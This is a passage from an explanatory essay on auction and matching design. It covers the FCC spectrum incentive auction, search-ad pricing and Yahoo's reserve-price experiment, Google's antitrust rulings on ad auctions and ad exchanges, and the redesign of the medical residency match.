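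The percentages are more useful than the dollar figures, because the simulated bill at 84 megahertz was only $2.8 billion, while the FCC paid $10.1 billion. The gap arose partly because the simulation assumed that every eligible station would take part, when fewer than half did. With only the UHF stations that took part, the simulated bill rose to $4.8 billion and the effect of withholding fell to 9.8 percent. If withholding raised the real bill by 9.8 to 13.5 percent, it added about $0.9 billion to $1.2 billion. The true effect could be larger, because the model mostly ignores owners with stations in neighbouring markets. But the model also assumes that owners know what each other's stations are worth, and it shows their incentives rather than their actual behaviour.

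Low participation therefore cost the FCC far more than withholding did. This is Klemperer's point about attracting bidders, applied to an auction in which the government is the buyer. Withholding would have been fairly easy to limit. The same study simulated a rule under which an owner who withholds one station must also withhold any others with higher scores, and this removed 71 to 89 percent of the extra cost. The designers knew about the weakness, which Leyton-Brown and colleagues mention in a footnote.

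### What the theory left open

Milgrom's article for SIEPR presents the auction as the result of decades of auction theory. A team that included Evan Kwerel, the FCC economist behind the 1994 rules, called operations research "essential" in *Operations Research Enables Auction to Repurpose Television Spectrum for Next-Generation Wireless Technologies*. Both accounts are right. Theorists explained why owners would hold out, which property rights would stop them and how to make the bidding simple. They could also prove that a failed check would not change an owner's best choice, but they couldn't say how much failed checks would cost. The FCC could not have used their design at national scale without the list of forbidden combinations and a fast solver.

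Some of the theory's practical advice also proved unreliable. Myerson's work implies that a buyer can save money by offering less to sellers who probably value their property less, so the FCC reduced its offers to stations with small audiences, over the owners' protests. *Artificial Intelligence and Market Design* tests the reduced offers using two sets of estimated station values. They saved money with one set, as long as the auction included VHF channels, but with the other set every alternative tried cost less on average.

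The rule linking the two auctions was expensive too. It extended a method that McAfee had devised for a much simpler market, in which all the goods are identical. Stations that left the reverse auction while the FCC was trying to clear 126 megahertz could not return, so the FCC had to keep them on the air after it lowered the target, even where buying them out would have been cheaper. In simulations, going through all four stages cost between 5 and 50 percent more than starting at 84 megahertz. The designers later proposed holding the forward auction first and stopping the reverse auction as soon as its cost exceeded the forward auction's proceeds. In the real auction, the frozen prices totaled more than $50 billion after one round, over twice what the mobile companies went on to offer, but the FCC continued the first reverse auction for a month.

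## Search advertising auctions and the Yahoo reserve-price experiment

Search engines hold an auction whenever somebody searches for a word that advertisers want. A travel agent might bid on "Hawaii", offering to pay a certain amount each time someone who searched for that word clicks on its ad. A search engine can test a new auction rule at any time on half of its keywords and compare the revenue with the other half, whereas the FCC can try a new rule only once every few years, on a sale that it cannot repeat. In 2008 Yahoo ran a similar test of a formula that Myerson had published in 1981.

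### From first-price bidding to the generalized second-price auction

From 1994, websites sold advertising for a flat fee per thousand showings. They negotiated each contract separately, and the smallest contracts cost a few thousand dollars a month. In 1997 GoTo, later renamed Overture and now part of Yahoo, began to sell advertising by the click for individual keywords. It listed ads in order of their bids, and each advertiser paid its own bid for every click. This was a first-price auction for several positions at once, and advertisers could change their bids at any time.

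*Internet Advertising and the Generalized Second-Price Auction* (Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz, 2006) uses a small example to explain why the first-price auction for search ads was unstable. A page has two advertising positions, and the top one gets 200 clicks an hour while the lower one gets 100. Three advertisers, A, B and C, value a click at $10, $4 and $2.

C will never pay more than $2, so B can be sure of a position by bidding $2.01. A then needs to bid only $2.02 to take the top position. But B would rather have the top position at $2.03, so A raises its bid to $2.04, and so on. Once the top position costs a little over $3, B does better to drop back to $2.01 and take the lower one. A then cuts its bid to $2.02 and the bidding starts to rise again, so no set of fixed bids is an equilibrium.

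Advertisers bought software to rebid for them, and those with the fastest software had an advantage. Suppose A's software reacts at once, while B and C adjust their bids by hand once a day. B gains nothing by bidding above $2.01, because A will immediately outbid it. The search engine collects about $2 a click, and would collect no more even if clicks were worth $50 to both A and B.

Google's engineers noticed that an advertiser never wants to pay more than it takes to stay ahead of the next one down. In February 2002 they introduced an auction in which each advertiser pays the bid of the advertiser immediately below, usually plus one cent. Economists later named this the generalized second-price auction, or GSP. With a single ad position, it is the ordinary second-price auction. Overture soon switched to it too. In 2005 Google's revenue was $6.14 billion, more than 98 percent of it from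 GSP auctions, and theorists were only starting to work out how advertisers should bid in them.

### When truthful bidding loses money

Suppose A, B and C all bid what a click is worth to them. A takes the top position and pays $4 for each of 200 clicks, or $800 an hour. B pays $2 for each of 100 clicks, or $200. Neither can do better, because A makes a profit of $1,200 at the top and would make only $800 in the lower position, while B would have to pay $10 a click to move up.

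Now suppose the lower position gets 199 clicks an hour instead of 100. A still makes $1,200 an hour by bidding truthfully. If A bids $3 instead, it drops to the lower position, pays $2 a click and makes 199 × $8 = $1,592 an hour, which is $392 more.

GSP is therefore not strategy-proof, even though nobody pays their own bid. In a second-price auction for one object, a bidder's own bid determines only whether they win, but under GSP it also determines which rival's bid they pay. Google's advertising materials blurred this difference by mentioning Vickrey and crediting the auction to "Nobel Prize-winning economic theory".

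The VCG mechanism would restore truthful bidding. In the original example, without A, B would get 100 more clicks worth $4 each and C would get 100 clicks worth $2 each, so A would pay $600. B would still pay $200. For the same bids, VCG raises $800 an hour and GSP raises $1,000. Edelman and colleagues suggest that search engines kept GSP partly because advertisers who had learned to bid below their values might be slow to stop, and revenue would fall in the meantime. VCG is also hard to explain to people who buy advertising.

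### Where the bids settle

Because advertisers can revise their bids at any time, Edelman and colleagues asked when they would no longer have a reason to. Suppose advertiser A holds the top position and B the one below. B can raise its bid without paying more, and this makes A pay more. But A can retaliate by bidding just under B, which leaves B in the top position at a price almost equal to its own raised bid. B can therefore safely raise its bid only to the point where swapping places with A would leave B worse off. Edelman and colleagues call a set of bids locally envy-free if it is an equilibrium and no advertiser would gain by swapping positions with the advertiser directly above and paying what that advertiser now pays.

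Let s be an advertiser's value per click and p the price it now pays. Let α be the number of clicks in its own position and α′ the number in the next one up. The bid at which it would be equally happy in either position is

b = s − (α/α′)(s − p).

Under this formula, B bids 4 − ½ × (4 − 2) = $3. C gets no clicks, so it bids its full value of $2. A then pays $3 a click, or $600 an hour, and B pays $200 an hour. Both payments are the same as under VCG.

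"Internet Advertising and the Generalized Second-Price Auction" proves that this always happens. If every advertiser below the top bids by the formula, each advertiser gets the same position and makes the same payment as under truthful VCG, and the search engine earns at least as much in any other locally envy-free equilibrium. The other equilibria can be far from this one. In the example, B could bid anywhere between $3 and $6, so the top position might cost twice as much. To choose among the equilibria, the paper models an auction in which the price rises and advertisers drop out one by one. That auction has only one equilibrium in which drop-out prices vary smoothly with values, and it is the one in which advertisers pay the least. No search engine runs such an auction, but the paper offers it as an approximation of how bids converge.

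Hal Varian, an economist who worked for Google, independently found the same condition and tested it on the company's data. He reported that it described the prices "reasonably accurately". Other researchers found that bids and rankings did not always settle under second-price rules.

Google's engineers had dealt with the worst of the bid cycling without this theory. Theorists then explained why the new rules were steadier, proved that advertisers should still bid below their values, and derived a formula connecting bids to values. The formula was the most useful of the three because a search engine has only the bids and can use the formula to infer advertisers' values from them.

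### The optimal reserve price

A seller who knew what clicks were worth to advertisers could set a better reserve price. Take a single bidder, and let F(r) be the probability that this bidder's value is below r, with density f(r). A seller who asks for r makes a sale with probability 1 − F(r) and earns r(1 − F(r)) on average. Raising r by one small unit brings in an extra 1 − F(r) from sales that still go through, and loses r × f(r) from sales that no longer do. Revenue is highest where the two are equal:

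r = (1 − F(r))/f(r).

If values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, then F(r) = r and f(r) = 1. The equation becomes r = 1 − r, so the best reserve price is ½.

The optimal reserve price does not depend on the number of bidders. In a second-price auction, a small change in the reserve price matters to a bidder only if every rival's value is below it. With n bidders, this has probability F(r)ⁿ⁻¹, which multiplies both the gain and the loss from raising the reserve and so cancels out. The derivation assumes that bidders' values are independent and drawn from the same distribution, and that r − (1 − F(r))/f(r) rises with r, so there is only one solution. It also assumes that an unsold item is worth nothing to the seller, which suits advertising well because an empty position can't be stored and sold later.

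The revenue gained from a reserve price depends on the number of bidders. For a single object with values between 0 and 1, a reserve of ½ raises average revenue by 25 percent with two bidders, from 0.333 to 0.417, but by only 0.3 percent with six. Economists had also found that real sellers nearly always set reserve prices well below the theoretical optimum. One possible conclusion was that reserve prices didn't matter much in practice.

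*Reserve Prices in Internet Advertising Auctions* (Ostrovsky and Schwarz 2009) shows that reserve prices matter more when a seller has several positions to offer. Suppose the top position gets one click, the next gets 0.7, and two bidders have values per click drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. With no reserve price, each bidder gets at least 0.7 clicks for free and they compete only for the other 0.3. The lower value averages 1/3, so revenue averages 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.1. A reserve of ½ raises average revenue to 0.475. Even with six bidders, and each further position getting 0.7 times the clicks of the one above, the reserve adds 45 percent.

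A higher reserve price also raises bids that were already above it. Edelman and Schwarz, in *Optimal Auction Design in a Multi-unit Environment*, give an example with two positions that get 300 and 200 clicks an hour, and two advertisers who value a click at $1 and $0.70. With a reserve price of 10 cents, the weaker advertiser pays 10 cents a click and bids 30 cents, which is what the stronger one pays. If the reserve price rises to 40 cents, the weaker advertiser pays 40 cents a click. The lower position is then less profitable, so by the envy-free formula the weaker advertiser bids 50 cents for the top one. The weaker advertiser's payment rises from $20 to $80 an hour, and the stronger one's from $90 to $150.

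Both advertisers get the same clicks as before, so the search engine's extra $120 comes entirely out of their profits. In a simulation with five advertisers, Edelman and Schwarz found that the best reserve price earned the search engine 68 percent more than no reserve price and cut the advertisers' gains by 59 percent.

### The experiment at Yahoo

Yahoo's search advertising business had raised its minimum bid by trial and error, from 1 cent in 1998 to 5 cents in 2001 and 10 cents in 2003. In 2008 it tried the formula on 461,648 keywords. Michael Schwarz worked at Yahoo and Michael Ostrovsky at Stanford.

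The formula requires F, the distribution of what a click is worth to advertisers, which advertisers do not reveal. Yahoo did have their bids, and over several weeks its researchers recorded the average number of bidders, the average bid and the standard deviation of the bids for each keyword. They left out the highest bid in each auction because the top advertiser pays the same however far its bid exceeds the amount needed to win the top position.

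They then assumed that values follow a lognormal distribution and tried many combinations of its mean, its standard deviation and the number of potential bidders. For each combination, they drew several hundred sets of values at random and calculated what advertisers with those values would bid in the equilibrium that Edelman and colleagues had described. They took F from the combination whose simulated bids best matched the three recorded figures. They had to estimate the number of potential bidders because the data excluded anyone who valued a click at less than 10 cents.

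By this method, the median keyword had an optimal reserve price of 20 cents. The optimal price was 9 cents or less for a tenth of the keywords and 72 cents or more for another tenth. The old 10-cent minimum was too low for almost 90 percent of the keywords.

Yahoo was wary of fully applying an untested theory, so it moved most keywords' reserve prices only 40, 50 or 60 percent of the way from 10 cents to the estimated optimal price, with the percentage chosen at random. A keyword with an estimate of 37 cents might get a reserve price of 23.5 cents. This caution probably cost Yahoo little revenue. In a simulation of a similar keyword with six bidders, the old reserve price earned 86 percent of the maximum revenue and the halfway price earned 96 percent. Setting the price too high by the same amount could have cost considerably more. Ostrovsky and Schwarz suggest that this may help explain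 why sellers generally set low reserve prices.

Yahoo randomly assigned 438,632 keywords to the new reserve prices and left the other 23,016 at 10 cents as a control group. It kept this group small because a pilot had suggested that the new prices would make money. The researchers compared 30 days in May and June 2008 with 30 days in August, after the new prices had taken full effect.

The new prices drove out some advertisers, and the average results page carried almost one fewer ad. Revenue per keyword rose by nearly 13 percent relative to the control group, but leaving out one control keyword reduced the gain to about 8 percent. The estimate was fragile because the number of searches for a word can change enormously between May and August. Mother's Day searches had collapsed, for example, while searches related to the Beijing Olympics had soared. When the researchers held each keyword's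 search volume at its earlier level, the gain was 2.7 percent, which is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The effect varied a good deal by type of keyword:

| Keywords | Share of revenue before the change | Effect on revenue |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | +2.7% |
| At least 10 searches a day | 81% | +3.3% |
| Fewer than 10 searches a day | 19% | −2.2% |
| Estimated optimal reserve of 20 cents or more | 93% | +3.8% |
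| Estimated optimal reserve below 20 cents | 7% | −9.2% |
| Fewer than 5.5 advertisers on average | 14% | about +10% |
| At least 5.5 advertisers on average | 86% | about +2.5% |

The theory predicts the larger gain on keywords with few advertisers. On rarely searched keywords, advertisers may not bother to adjust their bids, so a model that assumes careful bidding fits them badly. Yahoo also had less data for estimating what those advertisers would pay.

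Yahoo's pricing policy may have partly caused the 9.2 percent loss. The company gave advertisers with more attractive ads a lower reserve price, which the formula did not call for. When it raised a keyword's reserve price from 10 cents to 12, some of those advertisers could face a minimum below 10 cents. If they also valued clicks most, revenue would fall.

It is hard to say how much of the 2.7 percent gain came from the formula, because no group of keywords got a higher reserve price chosen without it. Yahoo might have gained something by setting a flat 15-cent reserve price for every keyword. The choice among the three percentages made no detectable difference. The formula seems to have worked well for finding keywords priced far too low but poorly for small corrections, and the authors say much the same about fine-tuning.

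There are other reasons for caution about the figure. Advertisers who realise that today's bids will set tomorrow's reserve price have a reason to bid less, and one month may have been too short for them to learn this. Yahoo ignored the problem, reasoning that each advertiser has little influence when there are many. Some advertisers priced out of one keyword may also have moved their money to a control keyword, which would make the measured gain too small. Yahoo did not let the researchers publish dollar amounts, but they estimated that gains on this scale could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars a year to search engines. Sue Decker, Yahoo's president, said that reserve pricing was "probably the most significant" of the upgrades behind an 11 percent rise in revenue per search, but she was describing the whole project to investors, who wanted good news.

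Even so, this gain is much better measured than those from the spectrum auctions, because Yahoo left 23,016 keywords unchanged for comparison. The theory contributed the formula for the reserve price and the equilibrium that linked bids to values. Yahoo supplied the bid records needed to calculate the reserve prices, the power to change them and the traffic to test them on.

### Google's pricing adjustments

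By 2006 Google was ranking ads by the bid multiplied by a quality score, which depended on how likely people were to click on the ad and on other factors. Each advertiser paid the smallest amount that kept it ahead of the next one. Suppose one advertiser bids $10 with a score of 10, and another bids $6 with a score of 5. The first wins by 100 to 30 and pays $3, because 3 × 10 = 30. If Google raises the second advertiser's score to 6, the first still wins, now by 100 to 36, but pays $3.60. The price rises by 20 percent even though the bids and the order of the ads stay the same.

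Google's score adjustments were economically similar to the FCC's bidding credits, but the FCC published its credits before the auction, while advertisers could not see how Google made its adjustments.

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had unlawfully maintained monopolies in general search and in the text ads beside search results. (A separate case concerns its display advertising exchange.) Much of the ruling dealt with Google's payments to be the default search engine on phones and browsers, but it also examined Google's ad auctions. One adjustment it described, called squashing, narrowed the gap between the scores of the winner and the runner-up.

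*Memorandum Opinion* (2025), Mehta's remedies decision for the US District Court for the District of Columbia, restates the main findings. For years Google raised prices through "barely perceptible and rarely announced tweaks" to its auctions, in steps small enough that advertisers would mistake the increases for ordinary fluctuations. In 2014 it also stopped letting advertisers restrict their bids to exact matches of a keyword and its minor grammatical variants, which raised prices by putting more bidders into each auction.

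None of these techniques requires a monopoly. Yahoo, the smaller company, also raised its reserve prices, though it phased in the increases and gave advertisers a grace period. But according to the court, Google could keep raising prices without fear that advertisers would leave. On that reading, auction design gave Google convenient ways to raise prices, and its market power kept the increases profitable.

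The federal government and the states asked the court to make Google report every change to its text ad auctions each month. Google answered that this could mean thousands of reports a year. Judge Mehta ordered it to disclose only material changes, and left the government, the states and a technical committee to decide which changes count as material, perhaps by setting a threshold for the expected increase in a typical advertiser's price. He refused to order Google to bring back exact matching, because he saw little evidence that advertisers still needed it now that software sets many of their bids. He also refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser or give advertisers more detailed data on individual ads. The judgment lasts six years.

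The remedies took effect on February 3, 2026. Google had already appealed, and the Justice Department and a group of states filed notice of their own appeal that day (Bloomberg Law, *Google’s ‘Home Run’ in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal*, 2026). Google argues that it "prevailed in the marketplace fair and square" (MediaPost, *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict*). The government wants the appeals court to make Mehta consider harsher remedies (MLex, *US DOJ, states argue appeal of Google Search ruling*, 2026). Both sides asked for a hearing as early as December 9 (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*), but the court had not scheduled one by October 21, the date of the US Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal* (2026).

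## Display advertising exchanges: when the auctioneer also bids

Google auctions search ads on its own pages, and it also helps to sell display ads, the banners and boxes on other companies' websites. It supplies software to the publishers that sell this space, supplies different software to many of the advertisers that bid for it, and runs the exchange where the two meet. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema, of the federal court in Alexandria, Virginia, ruled that Google had illegally monopolised the publisher software and exchange businesses and had illegally tied the two together. The government failed to prove a third monopoly, over tools for advertisers.

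### How one space is sold

When someone opens a newspaper's website, the page contacts the newspaper's publisher server, the program that decides which ad goes in each space, before it has finished loading. The server requests an offer from an exchange and sends it information about the page and the reader. The exchange forwards this to buying tools, which bid on behalf of advertisers. It then runs an auction and returns the result, and the server puts the winning ad on the page. All this typically takes milliseconds (Choi and Mela, 2018, *Display Advertising Pricing in Exchange Markets*). Google's server was called DoubleClick for Publishers, or DFP, and is now part of Google Ad Manager. Its exchange is AdX, and its best-known buying tool is Google Ads.

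A firm with all three roles can profit from choosing which exchange can bid first. DFP used to rank other exchanges by the average price each had paid in the past, but under an arrangement called First Look, it let AdX try to beat that average before requesting bids from the others. Suppose a rival exchange charges a 10 percent fee and has brought the newspaper an average of $3 per thousand showings. For this reader, the rival has an advertiser who would pay $6, leaving the newspaper $5.40. AdX has an advertiser who would pay $4. AdX keeps roughly a fifth of the price (Rijo 2026, *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies*), so the newspaper would get $3.20. That beats $3, so DFP sells to AdX without requesting a bid from the rival. Google earns 80 cents, plus whatever its buying tool charges the advertiser. The newspaper gets $2.20 less than the rival would have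 brought it and cannot detect the loss.

### Header bidding and Last Look

From about 2014, publishers responded with header bidding. They added code to the header of their pages that requested bids from several exchanges at once, before the page contacted DFP. The highest of these bids became the price that AdX had to beat. Rival exchanges could now compete for every reader, but AdX still bid last and knew what it had to pay to win, an advantage called Last Look.

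Its value is easy to calculate in a simple case. Take again two bidders with independent values spread evenly between 0 and 1, who each bid half their value in a sealed first-price auction. Now suppose that one of them bids through AdX, sees the other's bid b and can take the space at that price. It will do so whenever its own value is above b. The rival therefore wins with probability b and can expect a gain of

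(v − b) × b,

which is largest at b = v/2. The rival bids exactly as it did before, but the results are very different:

| Average per sale | Both bids sealed | AdX bidder has Last Look |
|---|---|---|
| AdX bidder's profit | 0.167 | 0.292 |
| Rival's profit | 0.167 | 0.083 |
| Publisher's revenue | 0.333 | 0.250 |

The AdX bidder now wins three sales out of four. The publisher loses a quarter of its revenue because it always gets the rival's bid instead of the higher of the two bids. The total in the second column is also lower than in the first, because the space sometimes goes to the bidder who values it less. The rival does even worse if the AdX bidder knows more about the reader, because the rival then wins mostly the readers that the AdX bidder didn't want. Outsiders bidding for oil leases next to a neighbour's discovery had a similar problem.

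Publishers could offset some of this by setting a higher floor, or reserve price, for AdX than for other exchanges. Google ended Last Look in 2019, when it changed its auction format.

### Bernanke

In a separate lawsuit filed in 2020, Texas and other states accused Google of running a secret programme called Project Bernanke. What follows is their account, not a finding by Judge Brinkema.

AdX ran second-price auctions at the time, and Google Ads often had two or more customers who wanted the same ad space. According to the states, from 2013 Google Ads sometimes withheld its second-highest bid. Suppose two of its customers bid $10 and $8, and the highest bid from any other buying tool is $5. If Google Ads submits both bids, the first customer pays $8 and, ignoring fees, the publisher receives $8. If it withholds the $8 bid, the publisher receives only $5, but Google Ads still charges its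 customer $8 and puts the other $3 into a pool.

The states say that Google then used the pool to win auctions that its customers would have lost. Suppose a Google Ads customer bids $5 for another space and an advertiser using a rival tool bids $6. Without the pool, the rival's customer would win and pay $5. But Google Ads raises its customer's bid above $6 and wins, the publisher receives $6, and the pool covers the extra dollar. The first publisher has lost $3 and the second has gained $1. The rival tool has lost a sale to an advertiser who valued the space less, and Google still has $2 in the pool to repeat this.

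In a 2021 court filing, Google acknowledged that the programme existed and that the company had not told publishers how it worked. Google denied wrongdoing and argued that other buying tools held comparable data.

The standard proof that truthful bidding is best in a second-price auction assumes that the auctioneer follows its announced rule. Winners and publishers can't check this, because the price depends on a bid that neither of them sees. An auctioneer that also bids has the opportunity and a reason to change that bid. Exploiting this takes very little theory, but it requires control of the buying tool and access to all its customers' bids.

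### The move to first-price auctions

Second-price auctions also worked badly with header bidding, because each exchange ran its own auction and the publisher then compared the resulting prices. Suppose one exchange has bids of $10 and $4, and another has bids of $6 and $5. The first sends the publisher a price of $4 and the second sends $5, so the second wins, even though the highest bidder was on the first. An exchange that switches to first-price auctions can send its highest bid instead and win more often. Rival exchanges started to switch in about 2017, and AdX followed in 2019.

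Advertisers can check a first-price auction more easily, since the winner should pay exactly what it bid. But bidding their true value is no longer their best strategy, so advertisers use software that estimates from past auctions how far below that value they can safely bid. The change made one kind of manipulation harder but made data about rivals' bids more valuable, and a company that runs the server, the exchange and a buying tool has a lot of that data.

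### What a floor is worth to a publisher

Before the switch, Choi and Mela tested reserve prices with one of the ten largest publishers in the United States, which had never used them in its exchange auctions. They grouped its advertising spaces into 12 pairs, matched for content, audience and revenue, and randomly chose one space in each pair. From October 19 to December 3, 2017, the chosen spaces had reserve prices calculated from theory, while the others kept a reserve price of zero. The new prices raised revenue by 32 percent on average.

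This effect is much larger than the 2.7 percent Yahoo measured on its search ads, but Yahoo already had a minimum bid of 10 cents. Twelve pairs is also a small sample. As at Yahoo, some advertisers may have moved to the control group, since at least one pair consisted of two positions on the same site.

Choi and Mela had calculated the reserve prices by assuming that advertisers treat every auction separately and bid what the space is worth to them. The experiment let them test this assumption, under which a higher reserve price would leave bids unchanged. Bids would fall if higher reserve prices made advertisers run out of money. Instead, bids rose, which suggested that many advertisers had to buy some minimum number of showings. When a reserve price shuts such an advertiser out of the cheapest spaces, it has to bid more than the other spaces are worth to it to reach the minimum.

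Choi and Mela estimate that this constraint affected 19 percent of advertisers when there was no reserve price and raised their bids by about 20 percent. With the experimental reserve prices, it affected 32 percent of advertisers and raised their bids by 25 percent. They therefore estimate that the experimental prices were about 27 percent too low and that correcting them would add another nine percentage points to the gain, though nobody had tested this model projection in the field. Still, the researchers learned something about advertisers from the field test that the theory had left out, and they could then add it.

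In 2019 Google's Unified Pricing Rules stopped publishers that used its server from setting a higher floor for AdX or for Google's buying tools than for their rivals. Suppose half of a newspaper's spaces attract only a Google Ads customer, whose value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and $2, and the other half attract only an outside advertiser, whose value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and $1. By the reserve-price formula, the best floors are $1 for Google's customer and 50 cents for the outsider, and they earn an average of 37.5 cents per space. The best single floor is 67 cents, which earns an average of 33.3 cents, or 11 percent less. Google's customer then faces a lower floor and the outsider a higher one.

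### The ruling and Google's defence

Judge Brinkema found that First Look, Last Look and the Unified Pricing Rules all helped Google protect its monopolies. Montoya (2026), in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*, writes that Google overcharged publishers for access to advertisers and took control of how they priced their space. Rival companies have since sued for damages, including PubMatic (2025), a competing exchange, which alleges that Google's conduct held back its growth and raised costs for advertisers. The court has not made those findings in PubMatic's case.

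Google argued that the government had defined the market too narrowly by leaving out ads in apps and on social media, and that the law does not require a company to share its tools with competitors. It also said customers benefit when the tools work together. In Google's view, Last Look was a side effect of how publishers had connected header bidding to DFP, and uniform floors kept the auction simple once an advertiser could reach the same space through several exchanges.

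The last two points have some merit, since Google did not invent header bidding and gave up Last Look voluntarily. But at about the same time it introduced uniform floors, which removed the publishers' main defence against a dominant exchange. The judge rejected Google's arguments about its server and exchange, though she agreed that the government had not shown Google's purchases of DoubleClick and Admeld to be anticompetitive.

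### The remedies of September 2026

On September 2, 2026, Judge Brinkema refused to make Google sell AdX. She also rejected proposals to make it sell the rest of DFP later if competition didn't recover, and to make it publish the code for DFP's final auction, which picks the winning ad. She called a sale "neither realistic nor needed", according to TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law*. Montoya reports that she thought a break-up would be complex, the government had not lined up a buyer, and AI might disrupt the market anyway. The European Commission disagrees and says that only a sale of part of Google's services would fix the same conduct (Constantin, 2026, *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange*).

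The judge accepted most of the conduct rules that the two sides had proposed, including some from Google. Google (2025) had offered to send AdX's live bids to rival publisher servers, drop the Unified Pricing Rules and never bring back First Look or Last Look. The rules will last six years instead of the fifteen the government asked for, and a court-appointed monitor and a technical committee will oversee them.

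Publishers regain some power over the rules, because they will be able to set different price floors for different exchanges and buying tools. They will also be able to reach Google Ads customers without using AdX. DFP has to give rival exchanges the same live auction data that it gives AdX. Google Ads is not allowed to steer bids towards AdX unless that serves the advertiser's goals. The data-sharing and connection rules do not cover DV360, Google's tool for large advertisers.

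Google will still write and run the software that chooses the winning ad, and publishers still won't be able to read its code. Publishing the code would have let them check how DFP compares offers, but it would not have exposed a programme like Bernanke, which altered bids before they reached DFP. An expert at the trial estimated that preparing the code for release would take 24 months.

Montoya doubts that conduct rules will be enough, because Google has tended to replace withdrawn policies with others that had a similar effect. The history from First Look to uniform floors supports her view. The government had asked the court to police several other ways of favouring AdX, including slowing rivals' responses and altering the data sent to them. A monitor who can inspect the code might catch these practices, so the monitor's powers are very important.

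The two sides were still disputing those powers in early October, when they filed competing versions of the final judgment. The government wanted AdX open to rivals within six months, and Google wanted twelve (Rijo, 2026, *DOJ seeks 6 months, Google 12, to open its ad exchange*). Under Google's wording, publishers outside the United States could wait up to 24 months. The Department of Justice (2026) called the remedies "substantial relief" but left open an appeal against the refusal to order a sale (Law360, *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*). Google welcomed that refusal and still wants to overturn the 2025 ruling (Axios, 2026, *Google won't be forced to break up its ads business*).

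## Matching doctors, kidneys and school places

Matching theory covers how to decide who gets what when people rank their options instead of bidding for them. It applies to training posts for young doctors, which hospitals do not auction; to kidneys, which are illegal to sell in the United States; and to places at public schools, which charge no fees.

### Stable matchings

Suppose that three hospitals have one post each and three doctors want them. Their rankings are:

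| | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | City | Lakeside | Mercy |
| Eli | City | Mercy | Lakeside |
| Farah | Mercy | Lakeside | City |
| City Hospital | Farah | Dana | Eli |
| Mercy Hospital | Eli | Farah | Dana |
| Lakeside Hospital | Dana | Farah | Eli |

A matching is stable if everyone finds their partner acceptable and no doctor and hospital prefer each other to the partners they got. Sending Dana to City, Farah to Mercy and Eli to Lakeside is not stable, because Eli prefers Mercy to Lakeside and Mercy prefers Eli to Farah. Eli and Mercy could discover this with a phone call and make their own arrangement.

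In 1962 the mathematicians David Gale and Lloyd Shapley proved that a market like this always has a stable matching. Their proof is a procedure for finding one, called deferred acceptance. Each doctor applies to their first choice. Each hospital holds on to the best application it has received, without committing itself, and rejects the rest. Rejected doctors apply to their next choice, and a hospital can drop the doctor it was holding if a better one applies. In the example:

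1. Dana and Eli apply to City, and Farah applies to Mercy. City holds Dana's application and rejects Eli.
2. Eli applies to Mercy, which prefers Eli and rejects Farah.
3. Farah applies to Lakeside. Nobody is left without a post, so the procedure stops.

The result is stable, because any doctor who prefers a different hospital has already applied there and lost the place to someone the hospital ranked higher.

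If the hospitals make the offers instead, City makes an offer to Farah, Mercy to Eli and Lakeside to Dana, and the procedure stops at once. This matching is also stable, but Dana drops from a first choice to a second, and Farah from a second to a third. In general, the procedure produces the stable matching that is best for the side that applies or makes the offers and worst for the other side.

When the doctors apply, no doctor can gain by misreporting their ranking. When the hospitals make the offers, Dana can gain by listing only City. She turns down Lakeside, which then makes an offer to Farah. Farah prefers Lakeside to City, so City makes an offer to Dana. If Eli tries the same thing, Mercy hires Farah, City hires Dana, and Eli has no job. Hospitals can also gain by misreporting when doctors apply. For example, City could get Farah by refusing everyone else. The economist Alvin Roth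 proved that no procedure that always produces a stable matching can prevent both doctors and hospitals from ever gaining by misreporting their rankings.

### The medical match

American doctors adopted a form of deferred acceptance eleven years before Gale and Shapley published theirs. Roth (2002) describes its origins in *The Economist as Engineer*. By the 1940s hospitals were competing so hard for interns that they hired students two years before graduation, knowing little about them. Medical schools stopped this by withholding transcripts until an agreed date. But students then held on to their offers in the hope of better ones, and many decisions were rushed at the last minute. So the profession set up a clearinghouse, now called the National Resident Matching Program (NRMP). After interviews, students and hospitals submitted rankings, which the clearinghouse used to assign students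 to hospitals. Its procedure was equivalent to deferred acceptance with the hospitals making the offers.

The clearinghouse in Newcastle, England, instead multiplied the two sides' rankings of each other and matched the pairs with the lowest products first. A doctor and hospital that ranked each other fourth scored 16, so both could easily be matched with somebody they liked less. Hospitals and students went back to making early deals, and Newcastle gave up its scheme. Of the eight British schemes that Roth studied, the two stable ones survived and four of the six unstable ones failed. The two unstable schemes that survived were the smallest, and each served a single medical school.

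The British regions differed in other ways too, so Kagel and Roth compared the procedures in a laboratory. Groups of twelve people played hospitals and workers, and anyone who made a deal early lost a dollar or two. With no clearinghouse, early deals cost each group about $8 a round out of a possible $24. Early deals were still as common after fifteen rounds with Newcastle's procedure, but had become rarer after fifteen with Edinburgh's stable procedure.

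In the mid-1990s American medical students began to suspect that the NRMP favoured hospitals, and discussed ways of gaming it. The NRMP hired Roth, who worked with Elliott Peranson, a specialist in running such matches. Letting the doctors apply would have been the remedy in a simple market. But around 1,000 of the more than 20,000 applicants each year were in couples who wanted jobs near each other, and none of the reassuring theorems held once couples took part.

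When couples apply together, a hospital can come to regret a rejection. Suppose one Boston hospital rejects Carlos to hold a wife's application, and another holds her husband's. The second hospital then gets a better applicant and drops the husband. The couple's next choice is a pair of jobs in New York, so the wife withdraws, and the first hospital has an empty post that it could have given to Carlos. Roth had shown in 1984 that with couples there may be no stable matching.

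No theorem established whether a procedure would work, so the designers wrote one and tested it on the rankings from past years. The procedure looks for applicants and hospitals that would prefer each other to their assigned matches, and repairs these cases one at a time. *The Redesign of the Matching Market for American Physicians* (Roth and Peranson, 1999) reports that it found a stable matching every time. Changing the order in which applicants were processed affected about one match in 10,000, but the program looped least often when couples came last, so the designers put them last.

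They then compared the new procedure with the old one:

| Year | Applicants | Got a different result | Did better under the new procedure | Could gain by shortening their list, old procedure | The same, new procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 20,071 | 20 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
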